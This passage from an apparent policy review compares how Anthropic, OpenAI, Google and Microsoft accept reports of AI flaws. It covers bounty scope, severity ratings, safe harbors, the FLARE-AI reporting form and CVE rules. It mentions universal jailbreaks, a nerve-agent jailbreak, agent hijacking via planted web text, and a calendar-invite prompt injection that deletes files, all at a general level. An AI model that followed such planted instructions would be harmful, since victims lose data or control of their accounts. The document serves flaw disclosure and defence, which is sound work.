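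The phrase in the survey's title supports the case for a separate channel. It comes from rules in which Google explains that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so the company should protect a useful feature instead of removing it. For example, if a social app lets people look up their contacts without a limit, a spammer could use it to build a huge database of users. The rules belong to a program that pays up to $13,337 for reports of such risks. The survey takes the phrase as a sign that companies are releasing products they know they can never directly fix. That seems a little unfair to Google, which used it to explain why these risks need different treatment from ordinary bugs.

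Google's rules exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations but refer people to a separate channel for problems with content. Google's new AI bounty in October 2025 kept the exclusion, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google argued that a bounty was the wrong format for such problems. It asked people to report them through its products and include details of the model and context, which could make a problem easier to reproduce.

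Five of the nine active supporters had a dedicated channel for AI reports, so the idea of having one is not very controversial among the companies that have thought most about it. The dispute is over what counts as an adequate channel. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's thumbs-down button, they got no acknowledgment, had no way to follow the report, and found nowhere to describe a jailbreaking method rather than a single bad answer. The button meets few of the needs the 2025 proposal identified. Someone whose technique works on dozens of dangerous questions would have to report the answers one at a time and hope an employee noticed the connection.

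Vendors may also have a reason they leave out of their policies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies fear creating a record of known dangers, since people harmed by a model could later use it to show negligence. This is plausible, but a survey of published policies cannot test it.

### Comparison with recorded incidents

To see whether policies cover the problems that cause harm in practice, the researchers examined the 1,130 incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database by the end of December 2024. They linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors.

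Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. The policies focus instead on problems such as unauthorized access and stolen models. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, for example, give considerable attention to model theft and to adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model misjudge what it sees. Those two problems account for less than 10% of the incidents.

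Part of this mismatch comes from how the database is compiled. Journalists and members of the public supply most of its entries, so it is far more likely to include an offensive chatbot than a security hole that a company quietly fixed. A good reporting channel would also keep some flaws from becoming incidents. The database may record few model thefts because theft is rare, because nobody detects it, or because companies fix the weaknesses in time.

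Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. OpenAI accounted for roughly a fifth of all company mentions in the incidents and 26% of those involving misinformation, a problem it excluded from its bounty. But a company with hundreds of millions of users will appear in more news stories than a small competitor, whatever its policy.

The comparison shows that few vendors have a disclosure policy that invites reports of bias or false information, the problems behind many of the incidents that reach the press. The data do not show whether such a report would have prevented any particular incident.

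### Comparison with research papers and the timing of changes

The researchers also examined 260 papers on attacks against AI, published between 2020 and 2024 at four leading security conferences. More than half dealt with weaknesses in the models themselves, such as data poisoning and model extraction. In this, the papers resemble the policies more than the incidents do, partly because of the conferences chosen. A researcher studying how chatbots discriminate would usually publish elsewhere.

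Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample stated that it would accept reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did so in 2023. This is a surprisingly long delay for an attack that threatens a company's own property, although vendors could have accepted such reports earlier under their general rules without saying so.

Archived policies show 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. Tripadvisor made the first in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Asana, which makes project-management software, made the next when it said it would consider reports of prompt injection. Piao and colleagues date this change to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another. Both dates are hard to believe because the term "prompt injection" came into use only in 2022.

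Companies rarely changed their disclosure rules for AI before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Seven updated them in 2023 and at least twenty did in 2024, including thirteen that added AI vulnerabilities to the issues they accept reports about. More than fifteen made changes in the first eight months of 2025, including seven that had not addressed AI vulnerabilities before. Microsoft revised its rules most often, mainly to adjust how it assessed and paid for reports.

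Overall, 38% of the changes concerned the products and problems that vendors accept, and 19% concerned exclusions. Vendors were therefore mostly opening their programs to AI reports, though usually on security grounds. They had begun before Longpre's group published its full plan in March 2025, as about 70% of the AI mentions date from 2023 and 2024. The plan may have influenced some of the later changes, but the survey did not collect companies' reasons for them.

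## What the leading developers' own channels accept and exclude

At the end of 2025, anyone could report a jailbreak to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, but none of the four promised to pay uninvited researchers for one. Their open programs covered flaws that let an attacker harm someone else through the product, for instance by reading a stranger's files. Anthropic and OpenAI paid for some jailbreaks, mostly ones that could help people make weapons, but only from researchers they had accepted in advance. Reports of any other bad output went to an email address, a form or a feedback button.

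| Developer | Open to anyone at the end of 2025 | Where other jailbreaks and harmful outputs went | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Disclosure policy for security flaws, with no stated reward | Email address | Public, paid security bounty under rules dated May 7 |
| OpenAI | Paid security bounty | Feedback form | Public safety bounty from March; permanent private bounty for biological misuse from July |
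| Google | Paid AI bounty for security and abuse | Feedback button in each product | More invitation-only hacking events planned |
| Microsoft | Paid Copilot bounty | Same portal as security reports, but unpaid | New bounty terms in November |

Meta paid for privacy and security reports about its language models, and xAI directed people to report model problems to its safety address. The most the EU Code requires of Mistral is a security channel, while China's rules require DeepSeek to have a complaints channel.

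### Security bugs

Google launched its current AI bounty on October 6, 2025. It covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The top base reward is $20,000, which multipliers can raise to $30,000. It goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. Google also pays for attacks that leak sensitive information, steal a model's parameters or persistently manipulate another person's AI assistant.

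SecurityWeek listed prompt injections and jailbreaks among the exclusions from Google's program. Prompt injection is still an obvious way to carry out several of the attacks Google pays for, and these should qualify because Google rewards attacks mainly for their results, whatever the method. For example, an attack should qualify if hidden instructions in a calendar invitation made Gemini delete the recipient's files, but it wouldn't if they only made Gemini insult him.

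Microsoft applies the same principle through severity ratings. Microsoft (2023) added AI to its existing ratings that August, so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss a flaw's impact in the same terms. In the November 2024 version, Microsoft rated some common attacks as follows:

| Attack | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attacker steals another user's data or acts on their behalf, and the victim does nothing | Critical |
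| Prompt injection | The same, but the victim has to click something | Important |
| Prompt injection | Attacker only changes what the model produces | None; treated as a "content-related issue" |
| Data poisoning | The model's output reaches or affects other users | Critical |
| Data poisoning | The output affects only the attacker | Low |
| Extraction of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | Any | Not in scope |

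Under these ratings, the nerve-agent jailbreak has no severity, because the user who attacked the model is also the one who reads the instructions.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000, depending on the flaw's severity and the report's quality. The company widened the program several times in 2025. It began paying for moderate flaws in February, and on December 11 it made all its online services eligible for bounties by default, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft broadens bug bounty scope to include any vulnerability affecting its services* (2025). It also narrowed the program in September by ending awards for model manipulation, the category that had included data poisoning.

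Anthropic did not offer to pay the public for security bugs until 2026. Through 2025, people without an invitation used its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covered ordinary technical weaknesses in its websites and apps and excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models." The 2026 bounty mainly changed who could be paid, and its rules still exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations.

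### Jailbreaks by invitation

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was about to test one with invited researchers. It wanted universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across many harmful questions) and offered up to $15,000 for those that produced detailed answers about weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. A second round, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, ran for about a week in May 2025. It paid up to $25,000 and tested a system that Anthropic had not yet released.

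By May 2026 the scheme had become permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block dangerous questions and answers. Researchers apply through a form, and those accepted get a secret set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a model with the same safeguards as Anthropic's latest public one. They earn more for extracting more detailed and accurate answers.

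OpenAI's similar *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) gave researchers three weeks from August 25 to apply. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later round into a permanent private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

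A fixed set of questions solves much of the problem that Brown and Jaycox described at Google. Staff have already decided that answers to these questions would be dangerous, so they can check whether a jailbreak works by asking them. They still have to judge whether a technique is new, but that is easier with a few dozen vetted participants than with a program open to anyone. Brown and Jaycox wrote in December 2024 that Google planned targeted grants for researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to develop objective ways of classifying their impact and spotting duplicates. So Google too thought better methods might change the exclusion.

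Google already spends heavily on invited research into AI security. At an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, participants filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. heise online's *Google* reports that the company paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities that year. If that total includes the Tokyo event, the event accounted for nearly half of it.

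Outsiders can be at a disadvantage when they apply to the invited programs. OpenAI asks for a researcher's affiliation and experience, which could count against a freelancer such as Kuszmar. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests letting newcomers qualify without a track record by showing their methods in a test environment that contains nothing secret.

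The other drawback is that both companies require a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's participants need its permission to reveal even a jailbreak that it has already fixed. It is easy to defend keeping the biology questions secret and delaying publication of a technique that still works, but a permanent restriction on discussing fixed jailbreaks is much harder to justify, especially for academics, who need to publish. The EU Code's limit of 30 business days on delays in publication wouldn't necessarily help participants, because joining a bounty doesn't by itself make someone an independent evaluator.

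### OpenAI's safety bounty

The public program that OpenAI opened on March 25, 2026 pays for some flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities. Most involve agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. For example, hostile text might hijack someone's browser agent, or an OpenAI agent might take some other action likely to cause material harm. The program also accepts reports of ways to expose OpenAI's proprietary information or evade account bans. Staff can move a report between this program and OpenAI's security program, so a researcher who picks the wrong one shouldn't have to start again.

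OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks. Its examples of what it won't pay for are rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine, but the exclusion also covers more serious jailbreaks, which belong in the private campaigns. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps." The second condition would probably rule out reports of a chatbot inventing court cases, since nobody can send OpenAI a discrete fix for hallucination.

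The forum essay criticizes the program for requiring that problems be reproducible at least half the time, though it acknowledges that the detailed rules allow less reliable exploits if their impact is high. OpenAI's announcement applies that threshold specifically to attacks that hijack an agent. Even so, 50% seems too strict for hijacking, because an attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page can reach thousands of agents and hijack many of them with a 5% success rate. Requiring researchers to measure the success rate, without setting a high minimum, would filter out flukes just as well.

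The rewards have also been modest. The maximum is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. When the forum essay appeared, the program had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay dates the program's start to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so the program may have begun privately. The essay favors the explanation that the numbers are low because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. The alternatives are that too few people know about the program or that OpenAI rejects too many reports. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it has accepted and refused.

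### Email addresses, forms and buttons

For jailbreaks that fit none of these programs, Anthropic asked people in 2025 to email its user safety team with enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. Its 2026 bounty rules give a different address, with "bug bounty" in its name. Anthropic also has a public form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. When it introduced a form of this kind in May 2025, it said it would contact people within seven days if their jailbreak succeeded, but it did not explicitly offer money.

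Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and to do its best to keep the reporter informed. It is unclear whether these promises extend to someone who emails a jailbreak, because they apply to vulnerabilities, and the policy excludes model testing from the vulnerabilities it covers.

OpenAI sends people to a feedback form about model behavior. In its bounty rules as of July 2024, OpenAI said that safety problems often need substantial research and that reports sent through the form would reach the researchers who improve the model. Those reasons justify a separate channel, but they don't justify leaving out replies or tracking.

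In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) argued for Google's feedback button on the grounds that it captures details safety staff need to diagnose the behavior, such as the model version and the user's context. Google's staff have had trouble reproducing reports, but Microsoft collects such details in an ordinary report. Copilot testers type "/id" in the chat to get a conversation ID and paste it into the steps to reproduce. Google could let researchers attach a similar reference to a full description of their method.

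Microsoft also has the best arrangement for content problems. People report them through the portal used for security bugs and select "AI derived harm" as the impact. They don't earn a bounty, but they can describe a technique properly, and the report goes to a team that handles outside research every day. In early 2025, Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* page for AI credited one researcher, David Noever, with the reason listed as AI safety, which is slight evidence that such reports have an effect.

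### Does this amount to broad scope?

All four developers accept a wide range of flaws, if their scope includes everything they give people a way to report. Someone who found bias in an image generator could report it through OpenAI's form, Google's button or Microsoft's portal. Anthropic's address is for safety issues, jailbreaks and "similar concerns", which could cover many kinds of flaws.

The yardstick also requires safety and trustworthiness flaws to count alongside security flaws, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google they don't. These companies offer published rules, a reply and perhaps money for security bugs, but little assurance that anyone will read a report about a biased model. All three therefore rate as diluted, as did Larkfield, the fictional developer with the thumbs-down button, which made the same division. Microsoft comes close enough to count as adopted for Copilot, though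 it promises little about how it will handle content reports.

Whether the nerve-agent jailbreak could earn a reward depends on the details of the invited programs. In September 2025 it might have qualified for OpenAI's bounty, which included chemical questions. The permanent programs at OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on biology. They would reward the researcher only if her technique also worked on their biological questions, and only after the company had accepted her and she had signed the agreement. Otherwise she would have to report the flaw by form or email, even though it is arguably no less dangerous than one that qualifies.

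OpenAI's safety bounty mainly adds agent problems to those the company pays people to report, so it doesn't change the verdict. But it weakens one argument for excluding safety flaws from bounties altogether. OpenAI's staff now assess problems that occur only some of the time and have no conventional security impact. They once considered such problems a poor fit for a bounty.

### Permission to publish and protection from lawsuits

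Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks "only to coordinate on the timing." But researchers must wait for its written notice before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it, so in practice Anthropic has a veto. The 2026 bounty rules keep this requirement.

OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules were somewhat better for researchers. Researchers had to keep findings confidential until the company authorized release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. In its November 2025 policy on assigning CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) asks people to stay silent while it works on a fix and then to agree on a timeline. The policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, though OpenAI calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities."

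Google requires anyone who wants a reward to give reasonable notice before publishing. Brown and Jaycox summarized its attitude as "we buy bugs, not silence", and added that Google often comments on drafts that researchers share with it.

Microsoft's current terms are stricter. Its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on November 20, 2026, require researchers to keep a submission confidential until Microsoft has fixed the flaw and withhold exploit details for another 30 days. Anyone who sets a deadline for the fix forfeits the bounty, which removes the pressure that a publication date normally puts on a company. Researchers can request one re-review of a decision within 30 days, but Microsoft also decides the re-review.

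If the waiting period before publication starts only when a flaw is fixed, researchers might never get permission to publish a jailbreak that has no complete fix. The time limit in the 2024 safe-harbor proposal would prevent this.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it decides who has done so in its "sole determination". The promise doesn't mention account suspensions. Unlike OpenAI's safe harbor, it also doesn't explicitly cover research on model issues, so people who report jailbreaks, as Anthropic invites them to do, can't be sure they are protected.

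Google's rules on prohibited uses of generative AI include an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. According to Brown and Jaycox, this exception lets journalists, academics and security researchers report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons. It should reassure people whose test prompts look abusive, but it is weaker than an explicit promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts.

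### Flaws that affect other companies

With any of these channels, Kuszmar would still have had to find and write to every affected company himself. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic told anyone whose vulnerability affected several AI services to "submit separate reports to each affected organization." It also promised never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere, which is useful because confidentiality terms might otherwise seem to forbid it.

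Microsoft's Copilot rules direct people who find vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model to OpenAI, which makes sense if only OpenAI can retrain the model. But a Copilot user may not be able to tell whether a bad answer comes from the model or from something Microsoft built around it.

OpenAI has a separate policy for reporting vulnerabilities that it finds in other organizations' software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explained that OpenAI published the first version in June 2025 because it expected AI systems to get better at finding security flaws. Under the September version, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer checks each finding, and OpenAI then reports it privately, usually through the vendor's preferred channel.

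OpenAI's policy for flaws it finds in others' software doesn't cover flaws in its own models or commit it to forwarding an outsider's jailbreak to Google or Anthropic. The policy also wouldn't clearly apply if OpenAI's staff found a jailbreak in a competitor's chatbot, because they report findings after confirming a security impact. Anthropic's similar policy generally excludes reports that outside researchers send to Anthropic. Both companies therefore count as ignoring coordination in these policies, although they may share some dangerous jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum.

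OpenAI also allows itself more freedom to disclose flaws than it gives people who report flaws to it. It normally waits for a vendor's consent before publishing, but may go public or contact a body such as CERT/CC or CISA if the vendor doesn't respond or fails to act diligently. Kuszmar turned to CERT/CC in much the same situation, when he couldn't reach OpenAI. OpenAI could add the same exceptions to its rules for incoming reports with little difficulty, at least for ordinary security flaws.

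### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard wording that could fill the gap in legal protection. A company that adopts its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agrees to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorized
- refrain from legal action over it
- exempt researchers, within limits, from terms of service that would forbid the testing
- support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them over authorized work

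The protection applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. HackerOne's customers can adopt it alongside HackerOne's 2022 safe harbor for conventional security research and display a banner on their program page.

The framework responds to uncertainty about whether federal policy protects AI research. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's wording doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, and that HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the framework extends to people who study safety and unintended behavior, so a test for bias could qualify even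 if it revealed no security flaw.

HackerOne's terms come close to what Longpre and colleagues requested in 2024, and go further by promising support against third parties. The exemption from terms of service should remove the usual grounds for suspending an account. But HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention suspensions, so even if a company adopted the wording, researchers might not know whether its automated systems could lock them out.

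When HackerOne launched the framework, it named Anthropic as a customer but named no AI developer as an adopter. The bounty rules Anthropic posted on HackerOne in May 2026 contain the company's own narrower promise, almost unchanged from 2025. OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd, and Google and Microsoft take reports through their own sites, so a banner on HackerOne would not cover those programs. Any of these companies could still copy the framework's terms into its own policy.

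## Comparison of reporting forms: is there a standard flaw report?

There was no standard flaw report at the end of 2025, or a year later. Developers, government agencies and incident databases each ask for different information, so someone whose flaw affects several companies has to describe it again for each. Researchers behind the 2025 proposal released a common form, FLARE-AI, in July 2026, but only a few organizations had agreed by then to receive its reports. The formats that standards bodies are developing mainly describe incidents.

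### Twelve forms compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems field by field for the FLARE-AI study. They examined most of the forms between July and September 2025 and two in January 2026. Four forms belong to AI developers. CERT/CC and CISA each run one, and the nonprofit MITRE runs another for ATLAS, its catalog of attacks on AI systems. The comparison also includes Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty platform for AI flaws, and three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and AIAAIC, a repository that independent researchers developed. The twelfth system, an OECD framework for governments, has no public form.

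| System | Problems accepted | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
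| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD framework | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 29 | No |

The forms have from 7 to 53 fields, but the number of fields is only a rough guide to how much information a form collects. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 7 fields and covers 11 of the kinds of information the researchers looked for. OpenAI's content form has at least 12 fields but covers only 8.

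The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD framework have the widest scope, covering vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents, but the organizations that run them can't repair a model. Each of the four developer forms covers only one kind of problem. The researchers chose the systems that people discuss most and left out Microsoft's portal, which takes both security bugs and harmful content, so developers' forms may look a little narrower here than they are as a group.

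Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Nine have some route to making a report public, and eight have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organizations. The last two counts are lenient, since both include Anthropic, which makes researchers wait for written permission to publish and tells them to contact other affected companies themselves. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness.

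The forms also classify problems in incompatible ways. Google's form classifies them by type of flaw, CISA's by effect on computer systems, and the OECD's by harm to people. CERT/CC's form has no such categories. Staff who receive a report written for a different form therefore have to classify the problem again.

Databases define even the word "incident" differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, published in 2025, quotes two definitions in its review of incident databases. The AI Incident Database includes alleged "near harm" events, but AIAAIC counts only events that become public and take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A near miss that only a tester knows about could qualify under the first definition but not the second.

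### Why the version and access route matter

Most of the forms ask for a model's name but have no set fields for its version or how the reporter accessed it. Developers told the researchers that they need both details. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, some with an extended thinking mode. People use it through Anthropic's website, an API, or other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor.

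If a report says only that "Claude" gave a dangerous answer, Anthropic's staff may have to try one combination after another. The access route also helps them work out who can fix the problem, because a fault that appears only in Cursor may come from something Cursor added, which Anthropic can't change.

Developers also want to know the reporter's location, because their legal duties differ between countries. Recipients called it critical, for deciding what to handle first, to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include this question.

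### How FLARE-AI works

Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. They wanted a short form because they thought a long one would discourage people from reporting, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail.

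FLARE-AI's answer is a form that changes with the reporter's answers. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the person answers yes to the third question, the site stops the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities. Possessing or sending such material, even as evidence, may be a crime, but only one of the 12 existing systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance about it. The site uses the other two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and to choose which further questions to show. For example, it asks about an attacker's methods only if malicious use is plausible.

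The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer, has a chatbot that adds a November 31 to monthly meal plans. A user who notices this in the phone app might fill in the form as follows:

| Field | Required? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter identifier | Yes | A pseudonym |
| System | Yes | Larkfield's chatbot, version 2.1 |
| Classification | Yes | No harm yet, no malicious use, no abuse material |
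| Description | Yes | Meal plans for November include a 31st day |
| Impact | Yes | Economic: someone may buy a day's food too many |
| Time | Yes | November 3, 2026, 6:40 p.m. |
| Steps to reproduce | No | Open a new chat in the phone app and ask for a November meal plan |
| Statistics | No | Happened in 14 of 20 new chats in the app and 0 of 20 through the API |
| Potential policy violation | No | Larkfield's help page promises correct dates |
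| Plans to publish | No | A blog post in 30 days |

This would be a hazard report. The optional entries are the most useful here. With only the required fields, Larkfield's staff might test the model through the API, find nothing wrong and close the report. Based on the statistics, they should probably look at the app first.

Under the yardstick, FLARE-AI's own form strictly counts as diluted because it makes the steps to reproduce a flaw optional, while the standard report that Longpre and Appel described in 2025 included them. This seems a sensible compromise, since a user who saw something alarming once can still report it, but two FLARE-AI reports may differ greatly in quality.

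The form may not fully solve the access problem either. In a sample report accompanying the study, the system's name is "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which covers three ways of reaching a model. Readers can tell that the attack requires the API only from the free-text entries.

At the end, the reporter can download the report as JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other organizations' software can process it. Based on her answers, the site also suggests developers, coordinators and databases that could receive the report, and it is designed to send one report to all those she selects. If another company's chatbot also invented a November 31, she could include that company without filling in a second form.

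FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers looking for unfixed flaws. Reporters can also leave out their contact details, but then they may never hear what happened to their reports. The 2025 proposal, by contrast, would have let reporters stay anonymous and still follow their reports.

### Advice, commitments and actual use

Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Cohere, Nvidia and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave advice on the design. Mark Jaycox, a co-author of the study, works at Google. Their involvement shows that people inside these companies took the idea seriously, but it doesn't commit any company to accepting a FLARE-AI report. Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, whose services were among the eight affected by Kuszmar's jailbreak, are not on the list of organizations consulted.

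Fewer organizations have committed to receiving reports. According to the study, several have agreed to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. When Zhu and colleagues announced the tool on July 1, 2026, they called it a demo and said it delivered reports to only "a few organizations". They were still working on the other connections.

CERT/CC's commitment is the clearest. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff will review each report and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers. Kuszmar reached CERT/CC without FLARE-AI, but many AI researchers have never heard of such coordinators, so the connection could help people who would otherwise write to only one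 company. It is less likely to help someone reporting a biased image generator, since CERT/CC's own form covers only vulnerabilities.

There is no public sign that any organization compared in the study has changed its form to match FLARE-AI's. As of early December, there was also no sign that the tool had moved beyond the demo stage, and no published count of reports sent through it. The site doesn't store reports by default, so such a count would probably have to come from the recipients.

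The tool could save time even without more recipients. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. A reporter can now write one thorough description, download it and send it herself, although she may have to copy the details into a company's own form if it requires one.

No one knows whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave this to future research, and acknowledge that they consulted mainly North American and European organizations. They also built FLARE-AI themselves and chose the criteria for comparing it with the other 12 systems. On those criteria, FLARE-AI covers 22 kinds of information and the OECD framework covers 21. This conflict of interest matters less for the field counts, which are easy to check, than for judgments about how well the design works.

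In a WIRED article by Knight (2026), *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, raised two other concerns. She said that projects like this might attract too many reports about minor problems, and that they need backing from credible, authoritative organizations. The first concern is serious because a tool like this can send one bad report to ten companies. Security researchers had warned the FLARE-AI team about near-duplicate reports and suggested software that could recognize similar reports even when they were worded differently.

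A bill in Congress might provide the official backing. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) in June. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group consulted on it. The bill would have NIST develop standards for reporting AI flaws. An amended text from the House Science Committee (2026) calls for either a national database of AI flaws or changes to an existing database to include them.

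This bill uses the researchers' term, "flaw", while the similar 2024 bill from Ross and Beyer concerned vulnerabilities and incidents. But reporting would be voluntary, and a statement from Ross's office, *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, describes a program for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. The bill had not become law by early December and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

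### Formats from AVID, the OECD, ETSI and ISO

AVID's format is closer to a flaw report than the others because it accepts reports of problems that have not yet caused harm and covers ethics and performance as well as security. FLARE-AI can convert its reports into this format, but no major developer appears to have adopted it for its own reporting form.

The OECD's framework has had more influence. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, from February 2025, sets out 29 criteria that countries can adopt and adapt to their own laws. The co-chairs of the OECD expert group behind it included people from the European Commission and NIST. According to the FLARE-AI study, the Netherlands and some other countries use the framework to share information internally. This counts as adoption by governments, but the framework does not give independent researchers a place to report flaws.

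ETSI based its format on the OECD's. In March 2026 it published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2*, which specifies a machine-readable incident record with 30 fields, eight of them required. The record must include information about the person or organization reporting, such as a name, postal address and email address. The product's name, its version and the steps to reproduce the problem are optional. A record could therefore meet the specification without identifying the model, which would make it almost useless to a developer trying to fix a flaw.

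The companion document, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), describes a decentralized directory to help people find incident databases and reporting formats. It notes that there is no common way to find existing databases and that they don't work together. It cites the March 2025 flaw-reporting proposal among its background references, but the record itself follows the OECD much more closely. The published specification still has placeholders where the web addresses for its technical schema should be, and there is no sign that developers or databases have adopted it.

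The OECD also asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner IEC to turn the framework into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, and work began in July 2025. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, slides by project editor Michael Garris, gives October 2027 as the target date and describes a working draft with 36 data elements. The draft is meant to stay compatible with the OECD framework.

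The standard's scope has widened since the project began. The original proposal, presented in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, covered only incidents "that have occurred". The working draft defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", which includes near misses, according to a note. A successful jailbreak in a researcher's own test might qualify under that wording, although the standard is mainly about describing harm.

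Garris says the finished standard won't specify which incidents people should report, who is responsible for reporting them or who should receive the reports. It could give Kuszmar and the companies he contacted a common way to describe a problem, but he would still have to find out where to send his report.

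## Database records: whether CVE and similar lists accept AI model flaws

The CVE list accepts a flaw in an AI product if an attacker can use it to breach security, for instance by getting an office assistant to leak a company's files. Jailbreaks and biased answers usually don't qualify, mainly because a flaw must have a security impact. People often blame the difficulty of patching a model or the lack of a fixed version number, but the CVE Program's rules already allow for both.

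### How a flaw gets an identifier

A CVE identifier is a shared name for a vulnerability, used so that vendors, scanning tools and IT departments all refer to it the same way. Organizations called CVE numbering authorities assign the identifiers. There were more than 530 of these authorities in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are companies that number vulnerabilities in their own products, and others are research groups, coordinators and bug bounty platforms.

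The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, set out the process:

1. The finder asks the authority whose scope fits best, which is usually the product's maker.
2. That authority decides whether the problem is a vulnerability.
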